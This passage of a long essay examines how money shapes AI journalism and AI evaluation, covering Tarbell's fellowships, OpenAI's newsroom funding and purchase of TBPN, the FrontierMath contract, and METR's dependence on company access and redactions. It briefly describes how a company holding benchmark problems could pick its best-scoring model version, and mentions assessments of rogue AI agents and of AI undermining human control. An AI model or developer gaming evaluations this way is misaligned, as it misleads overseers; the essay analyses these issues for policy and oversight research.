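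The Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy nonprofit in San Francisco, publishes *AI Frontiers*, which carries essays, many of them by outside experts. The Center also takes public positions on AI policy, and the editors have no separate publisher to protect them if an essay contradicts those positions. Outside contributors are freer to disagree because they have jobs elsewhere and lose little if the editors turn down their next piece.

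### Readers and investors

A newsletter funded by subscriptions may have thousands of small funders, and no single one can get the writer fired. *ChinaTalk*, a newsletter and podcast about Chinese technology and policy, sells subscriptions through the platform Substack. Other outlets combine subscriptions with advertising. For example, The Decoder's article *OpenAI decides the best way to fight critical AI coverage* ends with an offer of ad-free reading, a weekly newsletter and a report on AI six times a year.

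Subscribers can still influence a writer who fears losing many of them at once. Subscriptions are also an unreliable way to fund long investigations, which cost months of pay and may produce nothing. Tarbell makes this argument when it raises funds, saying that investigations of AI companies and their lobbying don't happen because newsrooms can't spare the reporters.

An investor, unlike a grantmaker, keeps a stake in the publication. Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, is an investor in *The Argument*, a magazine that launched in August 2025. In its November newsletter, Open Philanthropy (2025) listed the investment under its abundance and growth programme, separately from its AI grants. The newsletter doesn't include the terms, but investors often get voting rights or a board seat, either of which would give Open Philanthropy some say over who runs the magazine.

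The Washington Examiner's *Tech donors fund media fellowship shaping coverage of their pet issue* puts the sum at $1 million. It notes that *The Argument* has since published an article supporting the right to sue AI companies and a positive review of a book about the danger of human extinction from AI. These examples are weak evidence of influence, because an opinion magazine hires writers who already have opinions, and any magazine about economic growth would cover AI.

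### Paying a reporter in someone else's newsroom

Tarbell is best known for a fellowship that places reporters in newsrooms and pays their salaries. Fellows in the 2027–28 programme will train for three months and then spend nine months at a news organisation. The Tarbell Center's *Fellowship* page lists salaries of $75,000 to $120,000, or $115,000 to $135,000 for senior fellows, who need at least seven years of experience.

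Applicants take a work test and are interviewed by Tarbell before newsrooms interview them. Tarbell therefore decides whom the editors meet, and the editors can turn down any applicant. Once a fellow arrives, the newsroom's editors direct the work and can end the arrangement. The news site Semafor did so in 2025 after several weeks, without having published anything by its fellow.

Tarbell has the most leverage when the nine months end. A placement can continue for another year, and Tarbell has paid for some extensions. A fellow who wants an extension has a reason to keep Tarbell happy, and so does an editor who wants to keep a reporter at no cost. But fellows also need to impress other editors. Tarbell reported in 2025 that 42% of former full-time fellows had moved into journalism jobs at leading outlets.

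Funders with a different view of AI run similar programmes. The Pulitzer Center, a nonprofit that supports reporting around the world, chose nine journalists for its 2026–27 AI fellowship. Each gets up to $25,000 over ten months to report for outlets in their own country and, for the first time, must also carry out a plan to get the findings to people who can use them. In its announcement, *As Big Tech's Warnings Make Headlines, Meet the New AI Accountability Fellows*, the center accuses technology companies of "capturing media through grantmaking" and of pushing "extinction narratives". Its choice of fellows also reflects a view about which AI stories matter. Ford Foundation's *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants* lists $500,000 for the center from Humanity AI, the coalition of ten American foundations.

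The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that warns about the risks of AI, pays video makers and other online creators through its Digital Media Accelerator. YouTubers usually have no outside editor, so they may have to resist a funder's pressure alone. But creators own their channels, and if a grant ends, those with a large audience can fall back on advertising and viewers' donations, while beginners might have to stop.

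### The dispute over an NBC News story

Tarbell's fellowship became controversial because of a story about OpenAI's critics. On 15 October 2025, NBC News' *OpenAI accused of using legal tactics to silence nonprofits* reported that at least seven nonprofits critical of the company had received subpoenas (legal demands for documents or testimony). The groups saw them as intimidation. OpenAI denied this and said the subpoenas were related to its legal dispute with Elon Musk, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI accused of pressuring AI regulation advocates with subpoenas*.

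In December 2025, Tani revealed in Semafor's *AI critics funded AI coverage at top newsrooms* that OpenAI had complained privately to NBC about who paid for the reporting in an NBC article. The reporter was a Tarbell fellow, and the Future of Life Institute, one of the groups in the story, had given money to Tarbell. OpenAI did not object to the reporting itself. After the complaint, NBC quietly added a disclosure to the article.

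NBC should have told its readers from the start that the institute had helped to fund the reporter's fellowship, because the story covered OpenAI's treatment of the institute. According to the Washington Examiner, NBC disclosed that the institute partly funded Tarbell. But the institute's contribution was small. Manifund records a single grant of $150,000, which Civic Tech Field Guide's *Tarbell Center for AI Journalism* dates to 2024. That is 0.6% of Tarbell's recorded income to date, although the share was higher in 2025, when Tarbell had raised less. Coefficient has given Tarbell about 150 times as much as the institute has.

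Tarbell defended itself by pointing to its firewall. Its executive director, Cillian Crosson, told Tani that the centre "never directs coverage, assignments, or angles", and that OpenAI was trying to discredit the reporting instead of addressing its findings. Coefficient also said it was not involved in coverage decisions. People familiar with the arrangements at Bloomberg, NBC and the parent company of *The Verge* said that fellows worked under the newsrooms' own editors, though none would discuss it on the record. OpenAI declined to comment.

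This defence addresses the charge that Tarbell meddles in stories. Tarbell's critics, mostly people who want AI to develop quickly with few restrictions, object instead that newsrooms are accepting free labour from an organisation with an ideology, and that choosing the fellows is itself a form of influence.

How Tarbell selects its fellows matters. On its fundraising page, it says newsrooms neglect transformative AI and its risks partly because journalists are sceptical about them, which it attributes largely to journalists not having engaged with the evidence. Tarbell says it judges applicants on "journalistic excellence and understanding of AI, not ideological alignment". But an organisation that treats doubt about AI risk as a gap in knowledge may well think that applicants who worry about the risk are better informed. Even if Tarbell chose fellows neutrally, the programme would increase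 coverage of AI. It grew from seven fellows in 2024 to 16 in 2025.

The evidence that fellows' work is slanted is much weaker. The Washington Examiner reviewed articles by the 2025 fellows and found that AI safety and regulation were among their most frequent topics, but it gave no counts and did not compare the fellows with other reporters who cover AI. Reporters with no link to Tarbell also write about the topics it gives as examples, which include deepfakes, cheating with chatbots, biased models and the energy use of data centres. Both the Examiner and Tani acknowledge that some of the fellows' stories were positive about AI. The Examiner adds that negative headlines attract more readers anyway, and Tani notes that other stories criticised both OpenAI and its rival Anthropic.

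Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, has been a source for several of the fellows. In a review on Manifund, Hobbhahn says they prepare better questions and make fewer factual errors than more senior journalists. The praise won't persuade the critics, because Hobbhahn was recommending a $10,000 donation to Tarbell at the time and works in the field whose influence they object to.

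NBC took on its fellow in September 2025 and announced major layoffs the next month. A newsroom that is cutting staff will find it hard to turn down a reporter who costs it nothing, even if someone else has chosen the subject. Tani thought editors should be warier of such offers while public trust in the media is so low. Tani also asked an expert on nonprofit media ethics to comment, but the expert had ties to one of the organisations involved and declined.

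### Tarbell since the dispute

The dispute doesn't seem to have put newsrooms off. Tarbell's partners now include CBS News, CNBC, *USA Today* and *Scientific American*. In October 2026 the centre announced that it would give at least $10 million to newsrooms and media ventures by the end of 2027. A year earlier it had planned only a $500,000 pilot for such grants in 2026, and the first two awards alone total $730,000. As Roush reported in *Tarbell Center offers $10M in grants for AI journalism* (2026), $480,000 goes to *Machine Gods*, a new show by the technology journalists Casey Newton and Kevin Roose in partnership with the public broadcaster NPR, and $250,000 goes to an NPR team that covers power and influence.

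Tarbell's earlier grants to journalists were at most $20,000. The new ones will mostly range from $50,000 to $500,000, and a few could be worth millions, according to *Tarbell Center pledges $10 million for AI journalism by end of 2027* (Abu-Fadel, 2026). Crosson describes two firewalls, one between donors and the centre and another between the centre and the newsrooms. Tarbell names donors who give more than $10,000 and asks newsrooms to disclose its support. A stricter rule would make disclosure a condition of the grant.

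Larger grants make renewal more important. NBC could lose a fellow without much trouble, but a new show that starts with $480,000 from one funder may come to depend on that funder. Newton also has a personal tie to Tarbell. Creative Writing News lists him among the outside journalists who judge applications for the centre's smaller reporting grants. Roose has said that the centre did not interfere in editorial decisions when it worked with Newton's newsletter, *Platformer*.

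Tarbell's priorities for the new money include AI companies, lobbying and campaign finance. AI safety groups also lobby, so a grant to investigate groups that Coefficient funds would be a good test of the firewall.

In September 2026 Tarbell returned $28,650 that donors had given through Manifund, because Manifund had hired Caroline Ellison, who pleaded guilty to fraud in the FTX case. That was about 0.1% of Tarbell's recorded income, but Tarbell would have to close most of its programmes if it refused Coefficient's money.

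### OpenAI's money for newsrooms

OpenAI had been funding journalism for two years when it complained to NBC. Much of this funding goes through two nonprofits that support local news, the American Journalism Project and the Lenfest Institute. The figures below come from Axios' *OpenAI renews $5M bet on local news*, MediaPost's *Newsrooms Receive AI Grants Funded By OpenAI and Microsoft*, Abu-Fadel's *OpenAI adds another $10 million to Lenfest AI fellowships* (2026), and Nieman Lab, which covers the news business.

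| Recipient | Cash from OpenAI | Product credits | Use or terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| American Journalism Project, 2023 | $5m | $5m | Included grants to 31 local news organisations |
| American Journalism Project, renewal | $5m | $3m | Two years |
| Lenfest Institute, first round | $2.5m | $2.5m | Two-year AI fellows; Microsoft gave the same again |
| Lenfest Institute, 2026 | $5m | $5m | OpenAI is the only funder |
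| Axios, 2025 | undisclosed | some AI tools | Four local newsrooms for three years |

The first four rows add up to $33 million, but $15.5 million of that is credit for AI products. Credits probably cost OpenAI less than their face value, and a newsroom can't use them to pay a reporter. The credits also get newsroom staff used to OpenAI's tools.

The Axios deal comes closest to paying for news coverage directly. OpenAI funds newsrooms in Pittsburgh, Kansas City, Boulder and Huntsville, while Axios hires the reporters and says it has editorial independence. Axios's chief executive, Jim VandeHei, told Nieman Lab that the four newsrooms would continue if OpenAI stopped paying after three years, because a new newsroom takes about that long to approach profitability. If they are still losing money then, Axios will have to cover the losses, close them or ask OpenAI for more. The deal also lets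 ChatGPT use Axios stories to answer questions, so Axios reports on a company that both funds it and buys its work. Axios disclosed the relationship in its article about the American Journalism Project.

Most of the money in the other programmes supports technology projects, such as tools for transcription, translation, fundraising and searching archives. The Lenfest grants pay for specialists who build these tools inside newsrooms. Ben Werdmuller, a former technology director at the investigative newsroom ProPublica, hired two of them. In *The Lenfest AI Collaborative has additional funding*, Werdmuller (2026) recalls no pressure to abandon ProPublica's very cautious approach to AI. This is one participant's account of the newsroom's use of AI, not of its coverage of OpenAI.

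*How to Think About All That Funding from Open AI* (Tofel, 2026) estimates that OpenAI has given American newsrooms $25 million in cash through the two nonprofits and its own fund, many times what Microsoft or Google gave. Richard Tofel, who used to run ProPublica's business side and has occasionally consulted for both nonprofits, doesn't want newsrooms to refuse the money. But he thinks OpenAI almost certainly regards it as marketing that helps sell its products and may soften demands for regulation.

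Tofel advises newsrooms to name OpenAI as the source of the money, even when it arrives through a nonprofit, to spend more on investigating AI companies, and to expect the funding to end. Facebook was once a significant funder of news but largely withdrew, and Tofel thinks Google pulled back when publishers supported regulation. In CJR's *Are Tech Companies Allies or Threats to Press Freedom?* (2026), the director of Columbia University's Tow Center, which studies digital journalism, similarly urges publishers to reduce their dependence on technology companies quickly if those companies come to tolerate authoritarianism in order to do business.

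Tofel worries less about money from individuals who got rich from AI, because there will be many of them and they will want different things. Tarbell's funding is not yet that varied, since most of it comes from the fortune of one couple, Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna. Some newsrooms take money from both sides. The *Seattle Times*, for example, is a Tarbell partner and has also received support through OpenAI's programme with Lenfest.

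### OpenAI's purchase of TBPN

On 2 April 2026, OpenAI bought TBPN, an online talk show that had been interviewing technology executives since October 2024. OpenAI did not disclose the price. TBPN was still a daily three-hour programme in November, when Everything-PR's *TBPN Explained* (2026) advised public relations firms on how to pitch to it.

According to The Decoder, OpenAI promised that TBPN would keep control of its programming, guests and content. But the show was to report to Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of communications, and to help with the company's marketing. OpenAI also decided to shut down TBPN's advertising business, which had brought in about $5 million in 2025. The show's team of eleven had expected more than $30 million in 2026.

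The Decoder argues that the promises contradict each other, because OpenAI pays the salaries and can replace the staff at any time. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said he didn't expect the hosts to go any easier on the company. They may not, but they now have little protection if OpenAI changes its mind. When TBPN relied on advertisers, it could have offended one company and kept the rest, but its main support is now OpenAI's money.

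It is unusual for a news programme to report to the person responsible for its owner's public image. Private owners have always been able to fire editors, and some newspapers have done good work under owners with strong views, but a publisher at least benefits when readers trust the paper. Lehane's job is to improve OpenAI's reputation, and an interview that embarrasses the company makes that job harder.

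OpenAI has far more power over TBPN than the Future of Life Institute had over the NBC story. The institute provided a small share of Tarbell's funding, Tarbell paid the reporter, and NBC's editors decided what to publish. OpenAI owns and funds TBPN, which often covers OpenAI. That ownership is public, whereas NBC's readers had no easy way to learn about the institute's grant until OpenAI complained.

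## What changes when AI companies or governments provide the money?

Foundations can stop paying a grantee but seldom control anything else it needs, whereas AI companies often do. They hold the unreleased models and internal records that evaluators want to examine, and when they commission work, they may own the results and insist on secrecy. Few companies have as much power over an outside group as OpenAI has over TBPN, the talk show it owns. But even an evaluator that takes no money from AI companies, such as METR, can depend on them for access to models and records.

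### Gifts, pooled funds and contracts

Donations usually come with the fewest conditions. In September 2023 Google announced its Digital Futures Project, which included $20 million from its charitable arm, Google.org, for think tanks and universities that study AI. The first recipients included the Brookings Institution, the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and the R Street Institute, which favours free markets. These groups disagree about much of technology policy, so Google was probably not paying for one set of conclusions. They also have other donors and could survive without Google, though a director who hopes for a second grant has a reason not to annoy the company.

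Some companies fund policy organisations as members. In 2016, Amazon, Facebook, Google, DeepMind, Microsoft and IBM founded the Partnership on AI, a nonprofit that writes voluntary guidance. Its company partners make donations and its public-interest partners pay nothing (Leibowicz, 2025, *Regulating Reality*). Some critics think this brings the partnership too close to industry. Leibowicz, who worked on its projects, answers that most of its more than 120 partners are civil society organisations, many of which want to work with companies. But the number of partners of each kind doesn't show which ones the budget depends on.

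A pooled fund gives each company less control over grantees. In October 2023 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, announced an AI Safety Fund of more than $10 million. The four companies contributed, as did Jaan Tallinn, the Packard Foundation and other philanthropists. A company that disliked a grantee's results could not cut off the grant alone, but together the companies could let the fund run out. The Meridian Institute, an outside nonprofit, administered the fund at first, but the institute closed in 2025 and the Forum took over.

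The OpenAI Foundation is harder to classify because its wealth is mostly a stake in OpenAI. Manifund notes that OpenAI co-founder Wojciech Zaremba runs the foundation's AI resilience team. The team is recruiting a programme officer for AI model safety. If an evaluator published a damaging report on OpenAI and then applied to the team for funding, it would be asking a co-founder of the company for money, and its report might have reduced the value of the foundation's stake.

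Government grants can also include company money. The UK AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced models, runs the Alignment Project, which funds research on making AI systems behave as intended. The project has more than £27 million, and its backers include Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Amazon's cloud business, as well as charitable funders. Manifund found no published breakdown by funder, so a grantee can't easily tell how much of its public grant came from the companies. The institute does at least act as an intermediary between the companies and the researchers.

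Governments may also cancel grants they have already awarded. In spring 2025 the US National Science Foundation ended more than a thousand grants early, many of them for research on misinformation or diversity, after the Trump administration changed its priorities. A private foundation that loses interest in a subject more often lets its current grants run to the end.

| Form of support | Example | What the payer can withhold |
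|---|---|---|
| Donation | Google's Digital Futures Project | The next gift |
| Pooled industry fund | AI Safety Fund | Each company's share of future rounds |
| Company-linked foundation | OpenAI Foundation | The next grant |
| Government grant | Alignment Project | Renewal, and sometimes the rest of a current grant |
| Paid contract | OpenAI's contract for FrontierMath | Payment, ownership of the work, permission to disclose the deal |
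| Free computing and model access | METR's work with developers | Credits, unreleased models, internal data, staff time |

### OpenAI and FrontierMath

In November 2024, Epoch AI introduced FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics. Professional mathematicians wrote original problems, and Epoch kept nearly all the problems off the internet so that models could not learn the answers. OpenAI had commissioned the work, but the first version of Epoch's paper did not mention this. Epoch added an acknowledgement on 20 December 2024, the day OpenAI announced that its new model, o3, had solved about 25% of the problems. No earlier model had solved more than about 2%.

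Few people noticed the acknowledgement until January 2025, when a post on LessWrong pointed it out and complained that some of the mathematicians had not known who was paying. Epoch's associate director, Tamay Besiroglu, replied that the contract had barred Epoch from disclosing the partnership until around the launch of o3, and that Epoch should have negotiated harder for the right to tell the contributors.

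Epoch set out the terms later that month in *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* (2025). OpenAI had commissioned and owned 300 problems. It had the questions and solutions for all but 50, a holdout set that Epoch was still finishing. OpenAI would get only the questions for those 50. It had also agreed not to train its models on the material, but according to Besiroglu this agreement was only verbal.

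OpenAI's ownership would have mattered even if everyone had known about it. A company that holds the problems can gain an advantage over competitors that don't, even without training on them. For example, it can check which version of a model does best on the problems and announce that version's score.

The holdout set gives some protection, because a model that had learned the answers to the other 250 problems should do worse on the 50 it had not seen. But if a model's true success rate is 25%, its score on 50 problems will typically be off by about 6 percentage points through luck. The gap between its scores on the two sets would have to reach about 13 points before luck became an unlikely explanation, so the check would catch wholesale memorisation but could easily miss a modest advantage.

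In April 2025 Epoch tested the public release of o3 and published a score of about 10%, which was awkward for its customer, OpenAI. The score does not show that OpenAI had trained on the problems, because the two companies' tests differed. The released model was not the one OpenAI had tested in December, OpenAI had probably let its model use more computing power, and Epoch had since updated the problem set.

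Epoch promised to tell future contributors about industry funding and data access before they took part, and to disclose both publicly from the start. OpenAI also commissioned a harder set of 50 problems in 2025, and this time Epoch disclosed the commission openly and held back 20 of the problems. Epoch still takes money from the companies whose models it compares, but readers can now find out about it.

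### What METR accepts and refuses

METR refuses money from AI companies and can't accept donations made by their employees or at their direction. The rule on employees is expensive because the companies that build advanced AI employ many of the people who worry most about it and can afford to donate. METR's founder, posting on the Effective Altruism Forum as elizabethbarnes, explains that the group also has to compete with those companies on pay because it needs to hire people who might otherwise work for them.

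METR accepts government money and free use of developers' models. The UK AI Security Institute is among its donors, and the European AI Office pays it for technical assistance. That office enforces the EU's AI Act against some of the companies that METR evaluates, so a company could fairly ask whether METR is also working for its regulator. METR says the European contract provides only a small part of its income.

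METR's rules also cover the personal ties of its staff. Under its conflict-of-interest policy, staff record what each person contributed to an assessment and every potential conflict that person has. They then ask whether a reasonable person with no link to METR who read the full record would have "materially less trust in the assessment" (quoted by the social scientist Joe Bak-Coleman in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, 2026). METR says it reduces conflicts where it can and discloses the rest in its reports.

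The test's advantage is that nobody has to prove that a judgement was biased. It also covers friendships and old jobs as well as shareholdings. Its weakness is that METR's own staff decide what the reasonable outsider would think. In a small field, where colleagues and friends have often worked at the same few places, staff may think a tie is normal when it would surprise most readers.

### Rules for other evaluators

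Other evaluators have begun to write common rules. The AI Evaluator Forum, an association of twelve research organisations, has a voluntary standard called AEF-1. It sets minimum conditions for an outside evaluator's independence, its access to the model and what it tells the public. Covering all three makes sense because an evaluator with no financial conflicts of interest can still do poor work if the company allows it only three days with the model.

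*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes stricter rules for auditors, who would verify companies' safety claims using non-public information. Auditors would have to disclose their financial relationships, and people moving between an auditor and a company would face a cooling-off period. Standard terms of engagement would stop companies from shopping for a lenient auditor. The paper also proposes limiting how much equity an auditor may hold in a company it audits and how much of its revenue may come from one company.

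An equity limit is easy to justify because an auditor that owns shares in a company loses money when its findings reflect badly on that company. A limit on the share of revenue from any one client addresses the auditor's fear of losing that client. The international ethics code for accountants has a similar rule for financial auditors, requiring extra safeguards when one publicly listed client provides more than 15% of a firm's fees for two years running. AI evaluators would struggle to stay below that threshold because so few companies develop the most advanced AI. A specialist with five clients that each pay the same amount would get 20% of its revenue from each.

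Large consultancies would easily pass a test of how much their revenue depends on one funder. In September 2026 Anthropic named Accenture as the first firm to place evaluators inside Anthropic. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic pays for the work directly and that the two companies each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years. Even if Anthropic spent $1 billion entirely on fees to Accenture, that would be $200 million a year, roughly 0.3% of Accenture's annual revenue of about $70 billion.

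Yet Accenture has another commercial reason to keep Anthropic happy, which revenue limits don't address. It is already the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. If an evaluation showed that Anthropic's models were unsafe, Accenture would have to explain to its own clients why it relied on them.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) lists independence among its requirements for evaluators, who should hold no equity in the company and not depend on it financially or operationally. Anthropic acknowledges that paying its own evaluator is a poor arrangement and would prefer pooled or government funding, but says neither exists yet.

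Many contributors to *Frontier AI Auditing* work for organisations that do this kind of assessment or might want to, including METR and Apollo Research. These contributors know the practical problems well, but they are also helping to design the market in which their organisations would compete.

### Dependence on access

An evaluator can pay to use a public model but needs the developer's consent to use an unreleased one. The developer can attach conditions to that consent.

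According to *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, METR did its early work on OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude under confidentiality agreements and had no right to report its findings to anyone outside the companies. It also lacked the access needed for a proper evaluation. METR asked people not to say that it had "audited" either model.

By early 2026 METR could negotiate better terms. The four companies in its pilot assessment of rogue AI agents supplied their best internal models, including the models' raw chains of thought, the text in which a model works through a problem before answering. The companies had no right to approve the final industry-wide report, but they could redact non-public information about themselves. Any company could also withdraw silently before approving what would be published, so readers would not know if a fifth had joined and then left.

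METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) is unusually frank about how METR's need for good relationships with the companies influenced the design of the pilot and smaller decisions. METR objected to redactions only when it thought they were important. It sometimes left out an unflattering claim that it could not solidly defend and that had little bearing on its main assessment. It also tried not to invite comparisons between the companies, though a customer or legislator might have found these the most useful part of the report. METR stands by its conclusions.

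Anthropic has since loosened its terms for METR's reviews. When Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Anthropic could have vetoed the review or cut any part of it. It did neither, and METR made only small changes in response to its comments. Anthropic gave up the veto under an arrangement announced on 15 October 2026. It can still require redactions in categories fixed beforehand, such as customer data and details of model design, but METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six employees now have laptops and desks at Anthropic and can use its internal tools.

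The first large test came three weeks later. METR had studied how much AI was speeding up AI research at Anthropic, and most of the METR staff involved judged that the company's models were probably improving about twice as fast on well-specified tasks as they had before. Anthropic let METR publish its main conclusions but removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that the company wanted to withhold confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers".

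The reason is plausible, since anyone who fears a race to build more powerful AI should hesitate to publish instructions for going faster. But the same information would be valuable to Anthropic's competitors, so the company would have wanted to hide it anyway, and an outsider can't tell which motive led to a particular cut. METR listed the kinds of evidence it could not discuss, so readers know roughly what is missing. But they have to trust METR's interpretation of that evidence, much of which METR says could support more than one reading.

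Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, had warned about this in September. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argues that research on losing control of AI is too new for outsiders to rely on anyone's private judgement. Financial auditors can give a short opinion because they apply settled methods that other accountants know. Evaluators have no settled method for testing whether a powerful AI system would try to undermine human control, so their reasoning and evidence matter more than their verdict.

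Even so, METR's access gave the public information it would not otherwise have had. In a public report in August, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes the private version of the report as less certain. Its central estimate was just under two, which Anthropic considered more likely too high than too low, though it thought the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have informed readers better than "less than two".

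Evaluators also depend on employees who are willing to talk to them. In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. According to the Associated Press's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), the company cited a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information. It denied that the dismissals were related to safety concerns or speaking out.

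The three dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests ahead of safety. Korbak said that talking to METR was part of the job, and reported being told that the problem was the manner of doing so. The researchers wrote in a letter that they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

The messages that would settle the dispute are confidential, so outsiders can't tell who is right. A company can have good reasons to control what its staff share, even with an evaluator it has invited in, but it can also use such rules to punish candour. Either way, other OpenAI employees now have a reason to consult a manager or a lawyer before they answer METR's questions. That makes evaluations worse, because evaluators often learn which documents to request only when somebody mentions them. Anthropic, by contrast, has encouraged its staff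 to share information with the METR team as they would with colleagues.

METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes a policy that sorts information into six levels of confidentiality and covers METR's relations with AI companies, its policy work and its funding. Companies would be unlikely to give METR access without such a policy, but it also means that outsiders can't inspect some of the information that bears on METR's independence.

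### Shared donors and careers

Bak-Coleman thinks that rules like METR's miss the larger problem. The AI Evaluator Forum published an open letter asking AI companies to use "meaningfully independent" evaluators, and Bak-Coleman responded by mapping the ties among the forum's members, the AI companies and charities linked to effective altruism. In his account, billionaires invest in AI companies and fund the charities, the charities fund the evaluators, and staff move freely among the companies, charities and evaluators. He acknowledges a few exceptions, such as the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group.

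He asks how readers would react if the companies were BP and Shell, and a charity named "Carboniferous Giving" paid for the inspectors. The comparison is effective but inexact. Dustin Moskovitz and Jaan Tallinn, for example, were already rich when they invested early in Anthropic, and both give to groups that want AI companies under tighter control, which an oil company's charity would be unlikely to do for its own industry.

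The map combines ties that create different pressures. Bak-Coleman's fullest example is Page Hedley, who runs the evaluator Guidelight and previously worked at OpenAI, CSET and Longview Philanthropy. These ties come from past jobs, so Longview can't cut Hedley's pay, but someone who has spent years at such organisations will have absorbed some of their assumptions and may want to work at one again. Rajiv Dattani, another example, is on METR's board and was a founding adviser to Transluce, also an evaluator. That tie might make one group reluctant to criticise the other, but it gives no AI company power over either.

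METR's financial ties are mostly indirect. Its donors include Longview's pooled funds, Schmidt Sciences and Astralis, and it has received money on the recommendation of the Survival and Flourishing Fund. These funders also support much of the rest of the field. But METR also lists the Pew Charitable Trusts and the Packard Foundation, which are outside that group, and does not list Coefficient. A single safety funder would have trouble closing METR by withdrawing its money.

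It is also unclear which way the shared donors would push METR. A donor with shares in Anthropic gains if its models look safe, a donor who fears AI may want alarming findings, and a few donors are in both positions. If donors' influence made METR lenient, its reviews should show it. But in May 2026, METR (2026) concluded that an Anthropic risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because a staff survey that Anthropic cited was small and badly framed. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but said they might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

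METR evidently does not approve everything Anthropic writes. It is harder to rule out that funders influence which questions an evaluator chooses, even when the evaluator answers them honestly, because donors who worry about catastrophe will pay for evaluations of catastrophic risk. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) criticises plans for outside evaluation for concentrating on the most advanced models and the worst disasters. A school that buys an AI tutor, or a company that uses AI to screen job applicants, needs different tests.

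Personal ties are a more direct concern. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, concludes that it is not, and quotes METR's statement that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies. METR was also working from a research centre that hosted some of those employees. Gyges points out that an accountant who had lived with or dated someone at a client would generally be considered to have a conflict of interest. METR could move to another office more easily than it could find experts who have no friends in the industry.

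Gyges also rejects the comparison that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, drew with supervisors who work inside banks, because a bank can't send its supervisor away, whereas Anthropic can end METR's access at any time. The need to keep that access is the best-documented pressure on METR, which has itself described how needing good relations affected its work. It has reported nothing similar about its donors.

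Bak-Coleman argues that independence depends on what a reasonable outsider would believe, which is also METR's own test, so his case doesn't require proof of influence. But he supports his view of that outsider with analogies, not evidence of how readers react to the ties. He also used AI extensively to build the map and asks readers to report mistakes, so it is better treated as a set of leads than as a final count.

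### What an unconnected evaluator would need

An evaluator free of these ties would first need money that neither AI companies nor a few donors controlled. Kalkar and colleagues want the law to require AI companies to pay into a common fund. A separate administrator would choose the evaluator for each job and pay it as it completed agreed stages of the work. The company being evaluated could object if the evaluator had a documented conflict of interest, but it could not choose the replacement. The evaluator's pay would not depend on how many faults it found.

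In the United States, compulsory fees already fund the board that oversees company auditors, and drug companies pay fees towards the government's review of their products. Kalkar and colleagues contrast these arrangements with the way credit rating agencies were paid before the 2008 financial crisis. Banks chose and paid the agency that rated their securities, and could go to another if the first did not give them the top rating.

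Tech Policy Press' *A plan to fund independent assessments of general purpose AI* proposes a quicker route, in which the companies would voluntarily pool money in an assessment fund, starting with the members of the Frontier Model Forum. The fund would not have to wait for a law, but it would last only as long as the companies wanted it to. Meta's Oversight Board, which hears appeals against the company's content decisions, has a similar weakness. Meta put $130 million for the board in an irrevocable trust, but the board still relies on Meta to add more.

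The evaluator would also need a right to inspect the company. From 2028, an Illinois law will require large AI developers to undergo annual independent audits for catastrophic risk. California has set up a system for designating qualified evaluators but does not oblige any company to use one. A legal duty to be audited would stop companies from avoiding scrutiny altogether, but a company that could choose its auditor could still look for a lenient one.

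Finding independent staff would be the hardest part. Most people who understand advanced models well enough to examine them learned to do so at an AI company or a group funded by safety donors. Cooling-off periods would weaken those ties, but they would also shrink the pool of candidates, for whom METR already has to compete with the companies. A team recruited from accounting or aviation safety would have far fewer ties, but for its first few years it would need the companies' engineers to explain what it was examining.

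## Does funding change what researchers study and conclude?

The best evidence that funding and conclusions are associated comes from medicine, where researchers have compared thousands of studies by funding source. The evidence from technology research is thinner and consists mostly of individual cases. Nobody seems to have measured how philanthropic funding affects papers on AI policy. Funding can also influence research in several ways, and a rule that prevents one may have no effect on the others.

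### Four routes of influence

Selection is when funders choose which people and questions to pay for. Self-censorship is when researchers avoid a subject that might upset a funder, without being asked to. Framing is when they report a result accurately but describe it in a way that suits the funder. Interference is a direct attempt to change or stop a piece of work, or to get rid of the person who wrote it.

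| Route | Invented example | Evidence that would reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Selection | A foundation pays for five studies of rogue AI and none of AI in hiring | Lists of both funded and rejected applications |
| Self-censorship | An analyst drops a chapter that criticises a donor | Anonymous surveys, abandoned drafts, a writer's work before and after a grant |
| Framing | A paper finds a serious risk, and its summary calls the risk manageable | Readers who compare results with conclusions without knowing who paid |
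| Interference | A donor asks a director to withdraw a report | Emails, contracts and witnesses |

Of the ways funding can influence research, only framing leaves traces in the finished paper. Selection is harder to object to than the others because every funder has to choose what to fund, but it can skew a whole field even if every paper in it is honest.

### Industry sponsorship in medicine

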